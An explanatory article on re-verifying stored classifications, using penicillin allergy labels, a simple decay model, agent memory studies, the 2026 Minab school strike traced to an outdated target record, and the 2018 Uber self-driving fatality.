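# Re-verification of stored classifications in automated agents and monitors

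## What a stored classification is and how it becomes wrong

A stored (or cached) classification is a judgement about what something is, such as that a building is a military site or that a file is harmless, which a system saves so that later decisions can use it without repeating the check. Re-verification means checking the saved judgement against current evidence before relying on it further. Hospitals, credit bureaus, border agencies and web browsers all use stored classifications. So do language-model agents, which are programs in which a model chooses and carries out the steps of a task.

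Systems store results because checks take time, money or attention. *HTTP Caching*, an internet standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), explains that a cache, or store of earlier responses, reduces response time and bandwidth use. Under that standard, a stored response is "fresh" as long as a program may reuse it without "validation", which means checking with the original server that the response is still current. In medicine, a check takes staff and clinic time and carries some risk to the patient.

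### A penicillin label from check to use

A child takes amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin, and develops a rash. A doctor blames the drug and enters "penicillin allergy" in the child's record. Nobody reconsiders the diagnosis over the next thirty years. Then the patient needs an operation, and when the prescriber orders an antibiotic, the hospital's software displays a warning based on the entry. The prescriber picks another drug.

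Penicillin allergy labels are common and mostly wrong. In developed countries, 5% to 15% of people carry one, according to Mandacı, Kara and Metan (2026) in *Pharmacist-led penicillin allergy interventions and delabeling outcomes*, and only 0.5% to 5% of those people prove allergic on formal evaluation. A supervised dose of the drug, often after a skin test, is a good way to check a label. But *Patients' acceptance of a penicillin allergy de-labelling programme in primary care* notes that UK services lack the capacity to test most eligible patients. Inviting people by message does not clear the backlog either. In *Outpatient penicillin allergy de-labeling in primary care*, staff contacted 1,284 labelled patients and removed 110 labels, although 84 of the 87 patients who completed testing were negative.

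A penicillin allergy label strongly influences what prescribers do. *Cephalosporin use and patient outcomes following removal of penicillin–cephalosporin cross-reactivity alerts* (Zimmer, Zagari and colleagues, 2026) studied three hospitals whose software had warned against cephalosporins, a related family of antibiotics, whenever a patient's record listed a penicillin allergy. Among patients with conditions for which a cephalosporin was a first choice, 27% received one while the warning was in place. After the hospitals removed it, 67% did, and none had a documented allergic reaction to the drug. The hospitals also rewrote their guidelines and retrained staff between the two periods, so the warning does not account for the whole difference. *Association Between Removal of a Warning Against Cephalosporin Use*, a cohort study of 4.4 million patients, included a comparison site that kept its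 warning, and it also found that prescribing rose where the warning was removed.

### Three faults

The first fault is a label that was wrong from the start. Doctors sometimes mistake a viral rash for a drug reaction, or record an ordinary side effect as an allergy. Clerical errors also produce wrong labels. In 2004 an FBI agent filling in a watch-list form for Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian student at Stanford University, ticked the boxes in the opposite way from the instructions and unintentionally nominated her for the US no-fly list. According to the court ruling quoted in Papers, Please! (2014), he learned of his mistake only eight years later, while testifying in her lawsuit.

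A second check before storage makes this fault rarer. The agent in *PreAct* (2026) turns a task it has solved into a reusable program, then resets the environment and runs the program again. It stores the program only if the run finishes and an independent evaluator confirms that the task is done. The evaluator catches failures that produce no error, such as when a program fills in a contact form and taps "Save" but no contact is created. Because the agent performs every action twice, the method can't be used for sending a message or charging a card.

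A *stale* label was right when it was stored but is wrong now because the thing has changed. Zimmer and colleagues report that roughly 80% of people with a true immediate-type penicillin allergy lose it after ten years. These patients' records do not change when the allergy goes away. Good record-keeping alone does not prevent stale labels. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), a study of agents that inherit one-line memories from earlier work, distinguishes a memory's content from its provenance, the recorded link to the evidence behind it. When a memory goes stale, the link still leads to the right source record, but only someone who follows it will find that a newer record has superseded that source.

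The remaining fault is a sound judgement attached to the wrong subject. The U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned 8,185 consumers whose credit files carried an alert that they were a "potential match" to a name on the Treasury Department's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The credit bureau TransUnion compared only first and last names, the opinion explains, and thousands of law-abiding Americans share a name with someone on the list. Penicillin allergy labels have the same fault when a patient's record lists a relative's allergy as the patient's own or names the wrong antibiotic.

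Checking more often helps against staleness, but it does little for a label attached to the wrong object if the new check repeats the old matching rule. TransUnion would have found that the names matched however often it compared them. A failed re-check seldom shows which fault caused the error. Xanthos (2026), in *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows*, points out that a negative test today does not establish that a disease was absent years ago. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) had the same difficulty with four AI search services, which answer questions from web pages they have fetched. Anthropic's replies give the time of each fetch, and its answers were stale on 20 pages, compared with 3 on which a control answer also missed. The other three services disclose nothing about what they fetched or when. For OpenAI the counts were 10 and 9, and the researchers could not confidently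 distinguish stale answers from ones that were simply wrong.

### The simplest model

Let *e* be the probability that a label is wrong at storage, whether through a bad judgement or a bad match. Let *r* be the rate at which things of that kind change so that the label no longer fits. After time *t* the label is right only if it was right to begin with, which has probability 1 − *e*, and if the thing has not changed since, which has probability exp(−*r*·*t*). Multiplying the two and subtracting from one gives the chance that the label is wrong:

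P(wrong after *t*) = 1 − (1 − *e*)·exp(−*r*·*t*)

With *e* = 2% and *r* = 5% a year, the label has about a 7% chance of being wrong after one year and about 41% after ten. Within five months, the label is more likely to have become outdated than to have been wrong from the start. Halving the initial error to 1% would lower the ten-year figure by less than one percentage point, whereas a re-check of the same quality as the first brings the chance of error back to 2%. How often to re-check depends on the resources a check requires and the harm an error causes.

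The model assumes that things change at the same constant rate whether or not their labels were right when stored. It also assumes that a thing never changes back (a barracks that becomes a school does not become a barracks again) and never changes to match a label that was wrong. If either happens, the formula overstates the error.

Penicillin allergy offers a rough comparison. If 80% of true allergies fade in ten years, *r* is about 16% a year. Assuming every reaction was a true allergy, the formula gives 92% still allergic at six months and 20% at ten years. *Prevalence of beta-lactam allergy* cites a study of 740 patients in which 93% of those tested within a year of their reaction had a positive skin test, against 22% of those tested after ten years or more. The fit is close, but two points cannot establish the shape of a curve. The agreement is also partly circular, because the same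 article cites that study in support of the 80% figure. The study also compared different patients at different times since their reactions, rather than following the same patients over time.

If fading were the only cause of error, 20% of ten-year-old labels would still be correct, but formal testing finds that fewer than 10% of labels are. At least half of the labels would have been wrong from the start if the typical label were ten years old, but fading could explain all the errors if it were twenty years old. Each label's age is therefore worth storing with it.

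### How one error grows

The formula gives the chance that one label is wrong at one moment. The resulting harm depends on what happens to the label next, and errors grow through repetition, spread and self-reinforcement.

*Repetition* is the use of the same wrong label many times. *Beyond delabeling* observes that an allergy label from early life can affect the choice of antibiotic repeatedly throughout childhood. Suppose ten decisions in one week rely on a label that has a 7% chance of being wrong. There is a 93% chance that all ten rest on a correct label and a 7% chance that all ten fail together. If ten people instead each make a fresh check, with a 7% chance of error apiece and no common cause of error, the chance that at least one errs is 52%, but the chance that all ten err is about 3 in a trillion. The expected number of errors is 0.7 in both cases. Agreement among ten fresh checks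 is very strong evidence, but ten readings of one label provide no more evidence than the first, so an auditor who takes ten consistent decisions based on that label for ten confirmations is counting the same check ten times.

*Spread* occurs when other records copy the label or derive something from it. The hospital software's warning against cephalosporins, for example, was derived from a label about a different drug family. Correcting the original label does not correct the copies or anything derived from it. In *Outcomes of a penicillin allergy de-labelling implementation intervention in a UK hospital*, Powell, Hearsey and colleagues (2026) found evidence that the hospital had asked family doctors to amend their own records for 94 patients whose labels it had removed. The doctors did so for 42. Surviving copies may be one way an error returns. Xanthos cites a cohort of 88 patients whose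 labels had been removed, 15 of whom wrongly had the label again within a year despite an integrated electronic record, although the study does not establish how it returned. In Ibrahim's case, the judge ordered the government to correct its records so that the 2004 error would not spread further through agency databases.

*Self-reinforcement* is a feedback loop in which a label influences the evidence that could overturn it. A patient with a penicillin-allergy label seldom receives penicillin, so the uneventful dose that would refute the label rarely occurs. In the study by Zimmer and colleagues, none of 118 patients received a penicillin in the first period, and one of 117 did in the second. Penicillin would have been uncommon anyway because their conditions called for a cephalosporin first, but treatment still tested few of these labels. In other settings, the label also directs observers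 to a particular place, and they count whatever they find there as support for it. Mathematicians model this process with an urn in which each draw adds another ball of the colour drawn.

### Confirmation bias, in people and in software

Self-reinforcement resembles confirmation bias in people. In *Confirmation Bias*, Nickerson (1998) defines this bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour a person's existing beliefs, expectations or hypotheses. People may do this because they want to be right, but the definition does not require a motive. The reference entry *confirmation bias* also connects it with unmotivated processes such as anchoring, in which an early piece of information influences a judgement that someone should make afresh.

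For software, then, the term can describe behaviour: seeking, weighing or recording evidence in a way that favours the existing classification. Researchers can test for this by giving a system the same evidence with and without the earlier label and comparing the results. The term cannot mean attachment to a verdict or reluctance to admit a mistake, because the comparison measures neither.

An old label can influence a new judgment without biasing it, because a label that is right 93% of the time is itself evidence. If a new observation is ten times as likely when the label is wrong as when it is right, the odds in favour of the label fall from about 13 to 1 to 1.3 to 1. The label is still 57% likely to be correct, so keeping it is reasonable. A second, independent observation of the same strength lowers the probability to 12%, and the label should then be dropped. But a program that saves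 only the label, and not its reduced probability, starts the second comparison from 93% again, arrives at 57% again, and keeps the label. It will do the same however many such observations follow. The program is biased because it doesn't save the updated probability, even though nobody designed it to prefer old labels.

### What sets off another check

Whatever sets off a re-verification is its trigger, and there are three kinds: the clock, an event, and an imminent use.

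A clock trigger fires when a label reaches a set age. In its strict form, the label has an expiry, or time-to-live, after which it may not be used until it is rechecked. Because the trigger does not depend on detecting changes, it also rechecks things that have not changed, and a change just after one check goes unnoticed until the next.

An event trigger fires when a change or contradiction is detected. It wastes little effort as long as the signal arrives. The one patient in the study by Zimmer and colleagues who received a penicillin had tolerated the drug before, but that had not prompted anyone to update the allergy history.

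An imminent-use trigger prompts a check when someone is about to rely on the label. Powell and colleagues describe a hospital that encouraged its doctors to question an allergy record, particularly when it prevented first-line treatment. Such a trigger limits checks to labels that matter, but the checks come when time is shortest.

Designers often combine triggers. *Can LLM Agents Learn to Test?* (2026) sets out rules for an agent that tests mobile apps and stores what it learns about them. A new app version or a contradiction makes an entry "suspect", and the agent must then compare the entry with the current screen, with at most two retries, before using it. An entry that fails becomes "stale", and the agent no longer acts on it. If a re-check might change something in the app, the entry stays suspect until a later review. These are rules for a conforming implementation, and according to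 the paper, its archived code does not establish that they are enforced. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a verifier stores an agent's authorisation for a short, fixed period and drops it early if a registry announces a revocation.

Some time passes between any check and the action that relies on it, a delay called the check-to-use gap. For example, a program confirms that a user may alter a file, an administrator withdraws the permission, and the program then alters the file anyway. Security engineers call this flaw time-of-check to time-of-use, or TOCTOU. Checking at the moment of use shortens the gap, but closes it only if nothing can change between the check and the action.

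In a 1975 paper on computer protection, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of complete mediation, which requires a check of authority on every access to every object (passage reproduced in Shostack + Friends, 2005). They wanted designers to examine "skeptically" any proposal to gain speed by remembering the result of a check, and to update remembered results systematically whenever authority changes. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, lists the principle among those that "have failed to thrive". Recent designs for agents are meant to reduce the work of checking. *Matoi* (2026), a system for authorising what agents do, compares recomputing the evidence on every request with a cache that refreshes when something the evidence depends on has changed. The cached version still separately checks authority that can change.

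## The Minab school strike: a target list built on an old record

Armed forces identify possible targets years before attacking any of them, so their target databases hold many old classifications. On 28 February 2026, as the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in the southern town of Minab. US records still described the site as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the elite wing of Iran's military, although walls had separated the school from the neighbouring IRGC base for about nine years.

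Anyone can check the physical history of the site against commercial satellite images. Events inside the US military are much less certain, because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry and nearly every account of it comes from unnamed officials. They spoke mainly to Bloomberg, whose two long reports appeared in the Los Angeles Times, and to CNN. Straight Arrow News, Aydogan (2026) of the Turkish agency Anadolu and Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'* all retell one CNN report of 7 July 2026, so their agreement with it adds no evidence.

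### The strike and the death toll

The fullest public account of the strike comes from a UN fact-finding mission. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), the attack came between 10:30 and 11:30 on a school-week morning. One munition struck the school's lower floor, and shortly afterward another struck the upper floor, where children had moved. Weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk cruise missile. The mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the base, while Human Rights Watch's *Israel* (2026) reports at least eight in images from 4 March. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry also describe two missiles, but a reconstruction on the website of Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, lists the number of munitions that hit the school as an open question.

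Counts of the dead differ, and no complete list of names exists. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a reprint of CNN's reporting. Two other sources give 168 as the total number of dead. An introductory note to Mohammadi (2026), *The Children of Minab*, counts 110 students among them, and OHCHR's *UN High Commisisoner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (2026) includes pupils, teachers and staff in the figure. Some reports may have mistaken the total for the number of children.

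Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* reports 156 deaths, including more than 120 children, and the UN mission's figure is at least 156. Middle East Eye's *UN investigates strike Iranian girls school* reports at least 175. Bloomberg's total changed from nearly 200 in June to more than 150 in September, but its count of children changed little, from an estimated 120 to at least 123.

### How the label went out of date

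KSL reports that satellite images from 2013 show the school and the IRGC base inside one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Bloomberg's September account, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times), says the dividing walls and entrances were finished in 2017 or earlier. It also describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch, assembly rows and play markings on the ground. In an image from December 2025, dozens of people appear to be playing in the courtyard. The title of The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* indicates that the school was also easy to find online.

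Most accounts treat the building's classification as outdated. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon agency that maintains the main target databases, had classified the building as a legitimate military target when the site was part of the base, according to *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from Iran Chamber Society. Officers at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs US operations in the region, then created the strike coordinates from outdated DIA information, according to two people who spoke to CNN about the preliminary findings.

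Accounts differ on what the building was before the fence went up. Human Rights Watch describes it as a former part of the base, but Bloomberg describes a school "built on land that was part of a military compound". If the IRGC once used the building itself, its label was correct at first and became outdated. If the IRGC used only the land around it, the label may have been correct for the compound but wrong for that building from the start. A fresh look at the building would have exposed either mistake, but comparing the old coordinates with the old map of the compound would not have.

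### A warning outside the database

In 2019 an intelligence analyst examining possible targets in Iran noticed changes at the site and wrote remarks about them in a digital tool not connected to the official targeting database, according to people familiar with the matter cited in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst noticed the building appeared to be a school and told one other person. Neither the remarks nor the conversation changed the target record. An event trigger works only if the signal reaches whoever controls the label. Here a person detected the change about seven years before the strike, but that did not trigger a re-verification.

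The building came up for review several more times in the following years, the sources told Bloomberg, but nobody updated the targeting database. The public accounts do not explain why. Reviewers may have seen a base because the record described one, which would be anchoring. Or they may have been reviewing something else, such as the coordinates, or have recorded what they saw in another tool that was not connected to the database. Establishing anchoring would require comparing analysts who had the old label with analysts who did not, and nobody has reported such a comparison.

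Targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery, according to the New York Times. Images from about 2019 would already have shown the walls from 2017 and probably the play markings from 2018. If the figure is right, the officials could have questioned the label by examining the images they already had.

The official database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Pentagon created in the 1980s and which often relies on manual data entry. A more automated replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule, and both systems are in use. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, wrote in 2020 that MIDB was "unable to meet current needs". According to the targeting doctrine that Bloomberg reviewed, MIDB remains the authoritative source and the national database for both target lists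 and no-strike lists. At least two of the tools in which analysts record remarks on images have historically had no connection to it. An analyst could therefore notice that a site had changed, which is the hard part of re-verification, and record the change in one of these tools without updating the MIDB label, the only one that mattered for targeting.

The Pentagon knew that its target data could be out of date. In the mid-2010s some of its data for Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old, a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. Starting in 2017, analysts did the same for several thousand outdated targets in North Korea, using new satellite images. Updating the critical information took more than a year.

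### Why the checks before the strike failed

CNN's sources describe a re-verification trigger that worked as designed but that commanders overrode. Aydogan, citing CNN, reports that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about records that needed rechecking. Three people told CNN that senior commanders received warnings that the intelligence was years old and approved the targets anyway. Two of them gave "expediency" as the reason and said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. Cohen repeats their account in a later CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. None of the sources is named, and the Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the account.

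These alerts were clock triggers without an expiry, so a commander could see that a record was old but could still use it. According to CNN, much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, so a commander who saw many such alerts could not tell from them which record was wrong. A strict expiry would have forced commanders to either check a site or leave it off the first day's list. The military drawback is that a real naval base would have gone unattacked that day if no one had checked it.

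Analysts began updating the records before the war but did not finish. They updated mobile and higher-threat sites first, which left fixed sites such as the school largely unverified. This order reflects the danger of missing a target more than the danger of hitting the wrong one.

The administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, and attacks hit more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours, which left little time to update old records. At that scale, even a small rate of change can produce several errors. Suppose that 1,000 records are each ten years old and that one site in a thousand passes from military to civilian use each year. Even if every label was right when analysts stored it, the formula for stale labels gives each record a 1% chance of error, which means about ten wrong targets on the list. The true rate is unknown, but a commander would need to believe it was far below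 one in a thousand to expect no such error.

Officials in the Pentagon's inquiry said that staff in past conflicts took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and that Maven Smart System, the military's AI-enabled planning software, condensed much of this work into several minutes. The work included assessing how each target fitted the aims of the operation, and was not mainly a check on what each building was. Spending those hours might therefore not have saved the school, but it would have given more people time to look at the record, and the officials list the compressed schedule among the causes.

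The North Korea example is a partial defence of the commanders. If several thousand records took more than a year to update, nobody could have fully refreshed a list of 1,000 in the last days of February. But checking whether a building shows obvious signs of civilian use takes much less work than a full refresh, and in Minab those signs were visible in images that anyone could buy.

Review by specialists in civilian harm mitigation had also become routine, but it was not required. These specialists map the civilians around a proposed target, estimate who will be present and suggest lower-risk ways to strike. The Biden administration expanded their teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then dismantled most of them, reducing several teams by about 90% to fewer than 20 people in all, according to people with direct knowledge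 of the cuts. Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Straight Arrow News reports that officials later refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign.

The officials told Bloomberg that no member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site. They blamed both the staff cuts and a separate decision to leave the team out of planning, so restoring the staff alone would not have led to a review. They could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the site. A specialist who mapped the area around the "base" would have had good reason to look at the building next to it, but one who took the base's boundaries from MIDB might have placed the school inside them.

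According to US doctrine and current and former officials, every proposed target passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, a sequence the military calls the "kill chain". Each person in it can do their own job properly and still pass the error on. For example, a lawyer who considers whether an IRGC naval facility is a lawful target will correctly answer yes. Unless somebody in the chain examines the site again, the approvals are not independent safeguards, because they all rest on the same old classification.

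### Maven's part

Palantir's Maven software combines more than 150 data inputs into a single picture for commanders and supports work from targeting to command and control. In September 2026 Bloomberg wrote that the Pentagon had made it central to US military operations within the past year. According to people involved in the inquiry, staff entered the Minab site into Maven with the uncorrected IRGC label, along with other potential targets, and the site "ultimately emerged" as a recommended target for the first day. It is unclear from their account how much of the site's ranking came from the software and how much from people.

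DIA staff made the classification, and it was out of date long before Maven became central to US targeting. Nothing in these accounts suggests that AI produced the wrong label. The officials said some people at Centcom relied on the software too much and expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target. The officials did not know where that expectation came from.

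Palantir denies that it has to answer for the data in Maven or to spot flaws in the intelligence. Its spokesperson also told Bloomberg that nothing showed the software to be at fault in the strike. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts said the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of such tools often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract.

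Both sides could be right, because software can do everything its contract requires while its users believe it does more. If Maven had no function for detecting stale intelligence, the lack of a warning meant only that it had not checked for it, but a user who expected warnings would have assumed the record had passed. The question for the inquiry is who let that belief persist. No published evidence shows whether Centcom's training, the screen's design, or the former senior officers who now work for Palantir, some of them inside Centcom's headquarters, played a part.

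After the strike, Palantir added the kind of function that some staff had expected. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Maven can now re-review the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said the function had already caught some anomalies. These claims rest on one unnamed source and include no rate of missed errors or false alarms.

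Such a function could have saved the school only if it had access to the 2019 remarks, a recent image or a public map. A program that compared the MIDB entry only with other records derived from MIDB would have found no mismatch. Some targeting experts favour an automated comparison with sites such as Google Maps, with any mismatch referred to a person, and the Pentagon announced an AI project along these lines in June. Automation would make a quick check of 1,000 sites practical. It could also encourage the same reliance as before if users treat the absence of a mismatch as proof that the target is military.

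### What the law and US doctrine require

Under the law of armed conflict, an attacker may strike only military objectives and must do everything feasible to verify that a target is one. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out this duty to verify. It also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. The United States has signed but not ratified the 1977 protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards the duty to verify as customary law, which binds states whether or not they join the treaty.

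The law therefore has an imminent-use trigger, the duty to verify when planning or deciding on an attack, and an event trigger, the duty to call an attack off. It has no clock trigger, because the treaty sets no maximum age for intelligence. Under Article 52, if it is unclear whether a school or another normally civilian building is serving a military purpose, the attacker must presume that it is not. That presumption protects a school only if someone doubts the label, and nothing in the MIDB entry gave a reader reason to doubt it.

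Much of the legal argument is about the word "feasible", which lawyers usually take to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. A defender of the strike could point to the number of targets, the need for surprise and how long earlier updates had taken. Critics can reply that the United States chose the date and size of the attack and had itself cut the staff who might have checked. Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch argues in *Iran* (2026) that the findings "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake", even if nobody meant to hit a school. Amnesty International says the school's former link to the base suggests that US forces may have relied on outdated intelligence and failed in their duty to verify. The critics have the stronger argument, because a useful check needed only an image that the Pentagon already had or could easily have obtained.

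The US doctrine on targeting, Joint Publication 3-60, *Joint Targeting*, distinguishes vetting from validation. *Vetting* assesses whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. *Validation* assesses whether striking the target would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. Vetting is the main protection against an outdated label, because a target can pass validation based on a false description.

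Bloomberg's reporters reviewed the current joint targeting doctrine, including a non-public document that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. Under the doctrine, commanders are responsible for the decision to strike and must, with their planners, distinguish military objectives from civilian ones. Each combatant command should issue guidance on limiting civilian injuries and consider criteria for positively identifying a target. Once a command has assembled its target list, the commander may start vetting, which the doctrine describes as an "optional process". Former intelligence officials explained that in vetting, officials review any new images and any disagreement about what a target is. The April revision came after the strike, so its wording does not establish exactly which rules applied in February.

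One of the former officials called it "unthinkable" for a commander to skip vetting before the first day of a campaign, and Bloomberg reports that Centcom did vet targets in the run-up to the war. Making vetting compulsory would help only if the Minab site was not among those targets, which would mean that a commander chose to skip an optional step. If the site was vetted, the vetting missed an error that was visible from space.

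### The UN mission's findings

The UN Human Rights Council created its Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran in 2022 to investigate the crackdown on protests that year. The mission's report of 17 September 2026 also covered the US strikes. Its investigators interviewed 73 people and used satellite images, videos, photographs, munitions analysis and official Iranian statements. They concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a missile that missed the base or damage that spread from a strike on it.

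The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is the usual standard for UN inquiries and is lower than the standard of proof in a criminal court. The mission held that the school was clearly identifiable as a civilian building and found no evidence of military use. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's explanation that the strike was most likely caused by failures in target verification, "including reliance on outdated intelligence". The mission attributes this explanation to credible civil society organisations and treats it as consistent with its own findings.

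The mission concluded that US commanders acted recklessly, meaning that they were aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and went ahead, according to Reuters' account in The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. It did not claim that they knew the building was a school. Recklessness depends on what particular people knew. If CNN's sources are right that senior commanders saw warnings about old records and bypassed them, those warnings are strong evidence of awareness. The case is weaker if the warnings were general and nobody who approved the Minab target saw one on that record. The Pentagon has not released the files that could show which happened.

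Reuters also reports that, according to the mission, the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and failed to verify it adequately. This claim is hard to reconcile with the accounts from the Pentagon's inquiry, which trace the strike to the classification of a fixed site, and it needs to be confirmed in the UN report itself. If it is correct, US forces had two judgements to verify, one about the building and one about who was inside, and a recent image of the playground would have cast doubt on both.

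The Defense Department declined to comment on the UN report. A senior administration official said the United States "does not target civilians". President Trump at first blamed Iran, and in July he told Fox News that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened.

### What happened to the record afterwards

An error found in one record is a reason to check others of the same age and type. In the US military, some of that work is normally part of battle damage assessment, which has three stages. Within a week of the strike, analysts had completed the first two, which covered basic questions such as whether the missiles hit the intended target. In the third, the DIA usually examines all the relevant images and intelligence. Three sources told Cohen that nobody had ordered the third stage by early July, and they called the lack of a full review unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike.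 A US official disputed that criticism, saying the Pentagon's independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage.

Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had ordered that inquiry and put an Air Force general from outside the command in charge. The general submitted a report in April. Centcom then let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, Cohen's sources said, although it could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes on Iran avoid similar mistakes. It is not publicly known how many other old entries the Pentagon has re-checked since February.

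In mid-October, advisers to Hegseth were planning to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, which again relies on unnamed sources. News coverage up to 4 December 2026 showed no sign that the report had been released. Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to force its release. The House version would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon still describes the investigation as ongoing, which would mean the 30 days have not begun.

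## Two self-driving collisions: one label changed too often, one not revised

The label on the Minab school went uncorrected for years. A self-driving car re-labels the objects around it many times a second, but frequent checking can also go wrong. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the software in an Uber test car kept changing its label for a woman crossing the road, and each change discarded its record of her earlier movements. In San Francisco in October 2023, the software in a Cruise robotaxi misclassified a collision and acted on that label for several seconds while its sensors collected evidence against it.

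### Tempe, March 2018

Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue at 9:58 p.m., away from any crosswalk, when a modified Volvo SUV hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Uber's automated driving software was driving, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data.

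The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), it then predicted the object's path from the typical goal of that class and the object's tracking history (its earlier positions). For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to continue along the lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its tracking history.

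The table gives the classes and predictions for Herzberg. The first detection came from radar and the rest from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
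| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking withheld |
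| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm sounds, plan for gradual slowing |

The effect of the lost history is clearest at 2.6 seconds before impact. The software had been tracking something in the road for three seconds, but "bicycle" was a new class, so it predicted a stationary object. A tenth of a second later, with the class unchanged, it predicted that the bicycle would travel along the next lane. Herzberg was in fact walking across the lanes. At an ordinary pace of 1.3 metres per second, she would have moved more than three metres sideways since the first lidar detection, nearly the width of a traffic lane. That change in position alone indicated that she was heading towards the car's lane, regardless of how the software classified her.

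The software was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, which the NTSB gives as the reason it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Keeping her tracking history might therefore not have been enough, because the software would still have tended to predict that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along the lane.

### The delay before braking

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder or more abruptly than set limits. The software then withheld braking for one second, a step called action suppression. During that second, either the software was supposed to verify the hazard and work out another path, or the supervisor was supposed to take over. She received no alert when the second began. Uber had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could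 make a car brake violently when it didn't need to.

When the second ended, the software could brake hard only to prevent the collision entirely, not to make the impact less severe. By then it could not avoid a collision within the limits, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown.

Removing the delay alone would not have prevented the collision, because the system recognized the hazard too late for the car to stop. By a rough calculation, braking at the permitted limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have lowered the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so reaching full force took 1.4 seconds. Uber later quadrupled that build-up limit, and with the higher limit the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

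Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. In a simulation by Volvo, the system braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement, because the slower car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

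The NTSB named the supervisor's inattention as the probable cause. She began looking down towards her phone six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid or soften the crash. But Uber relied on her to catch the errors it expected its software to make, and the NTSB listed the company's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors.

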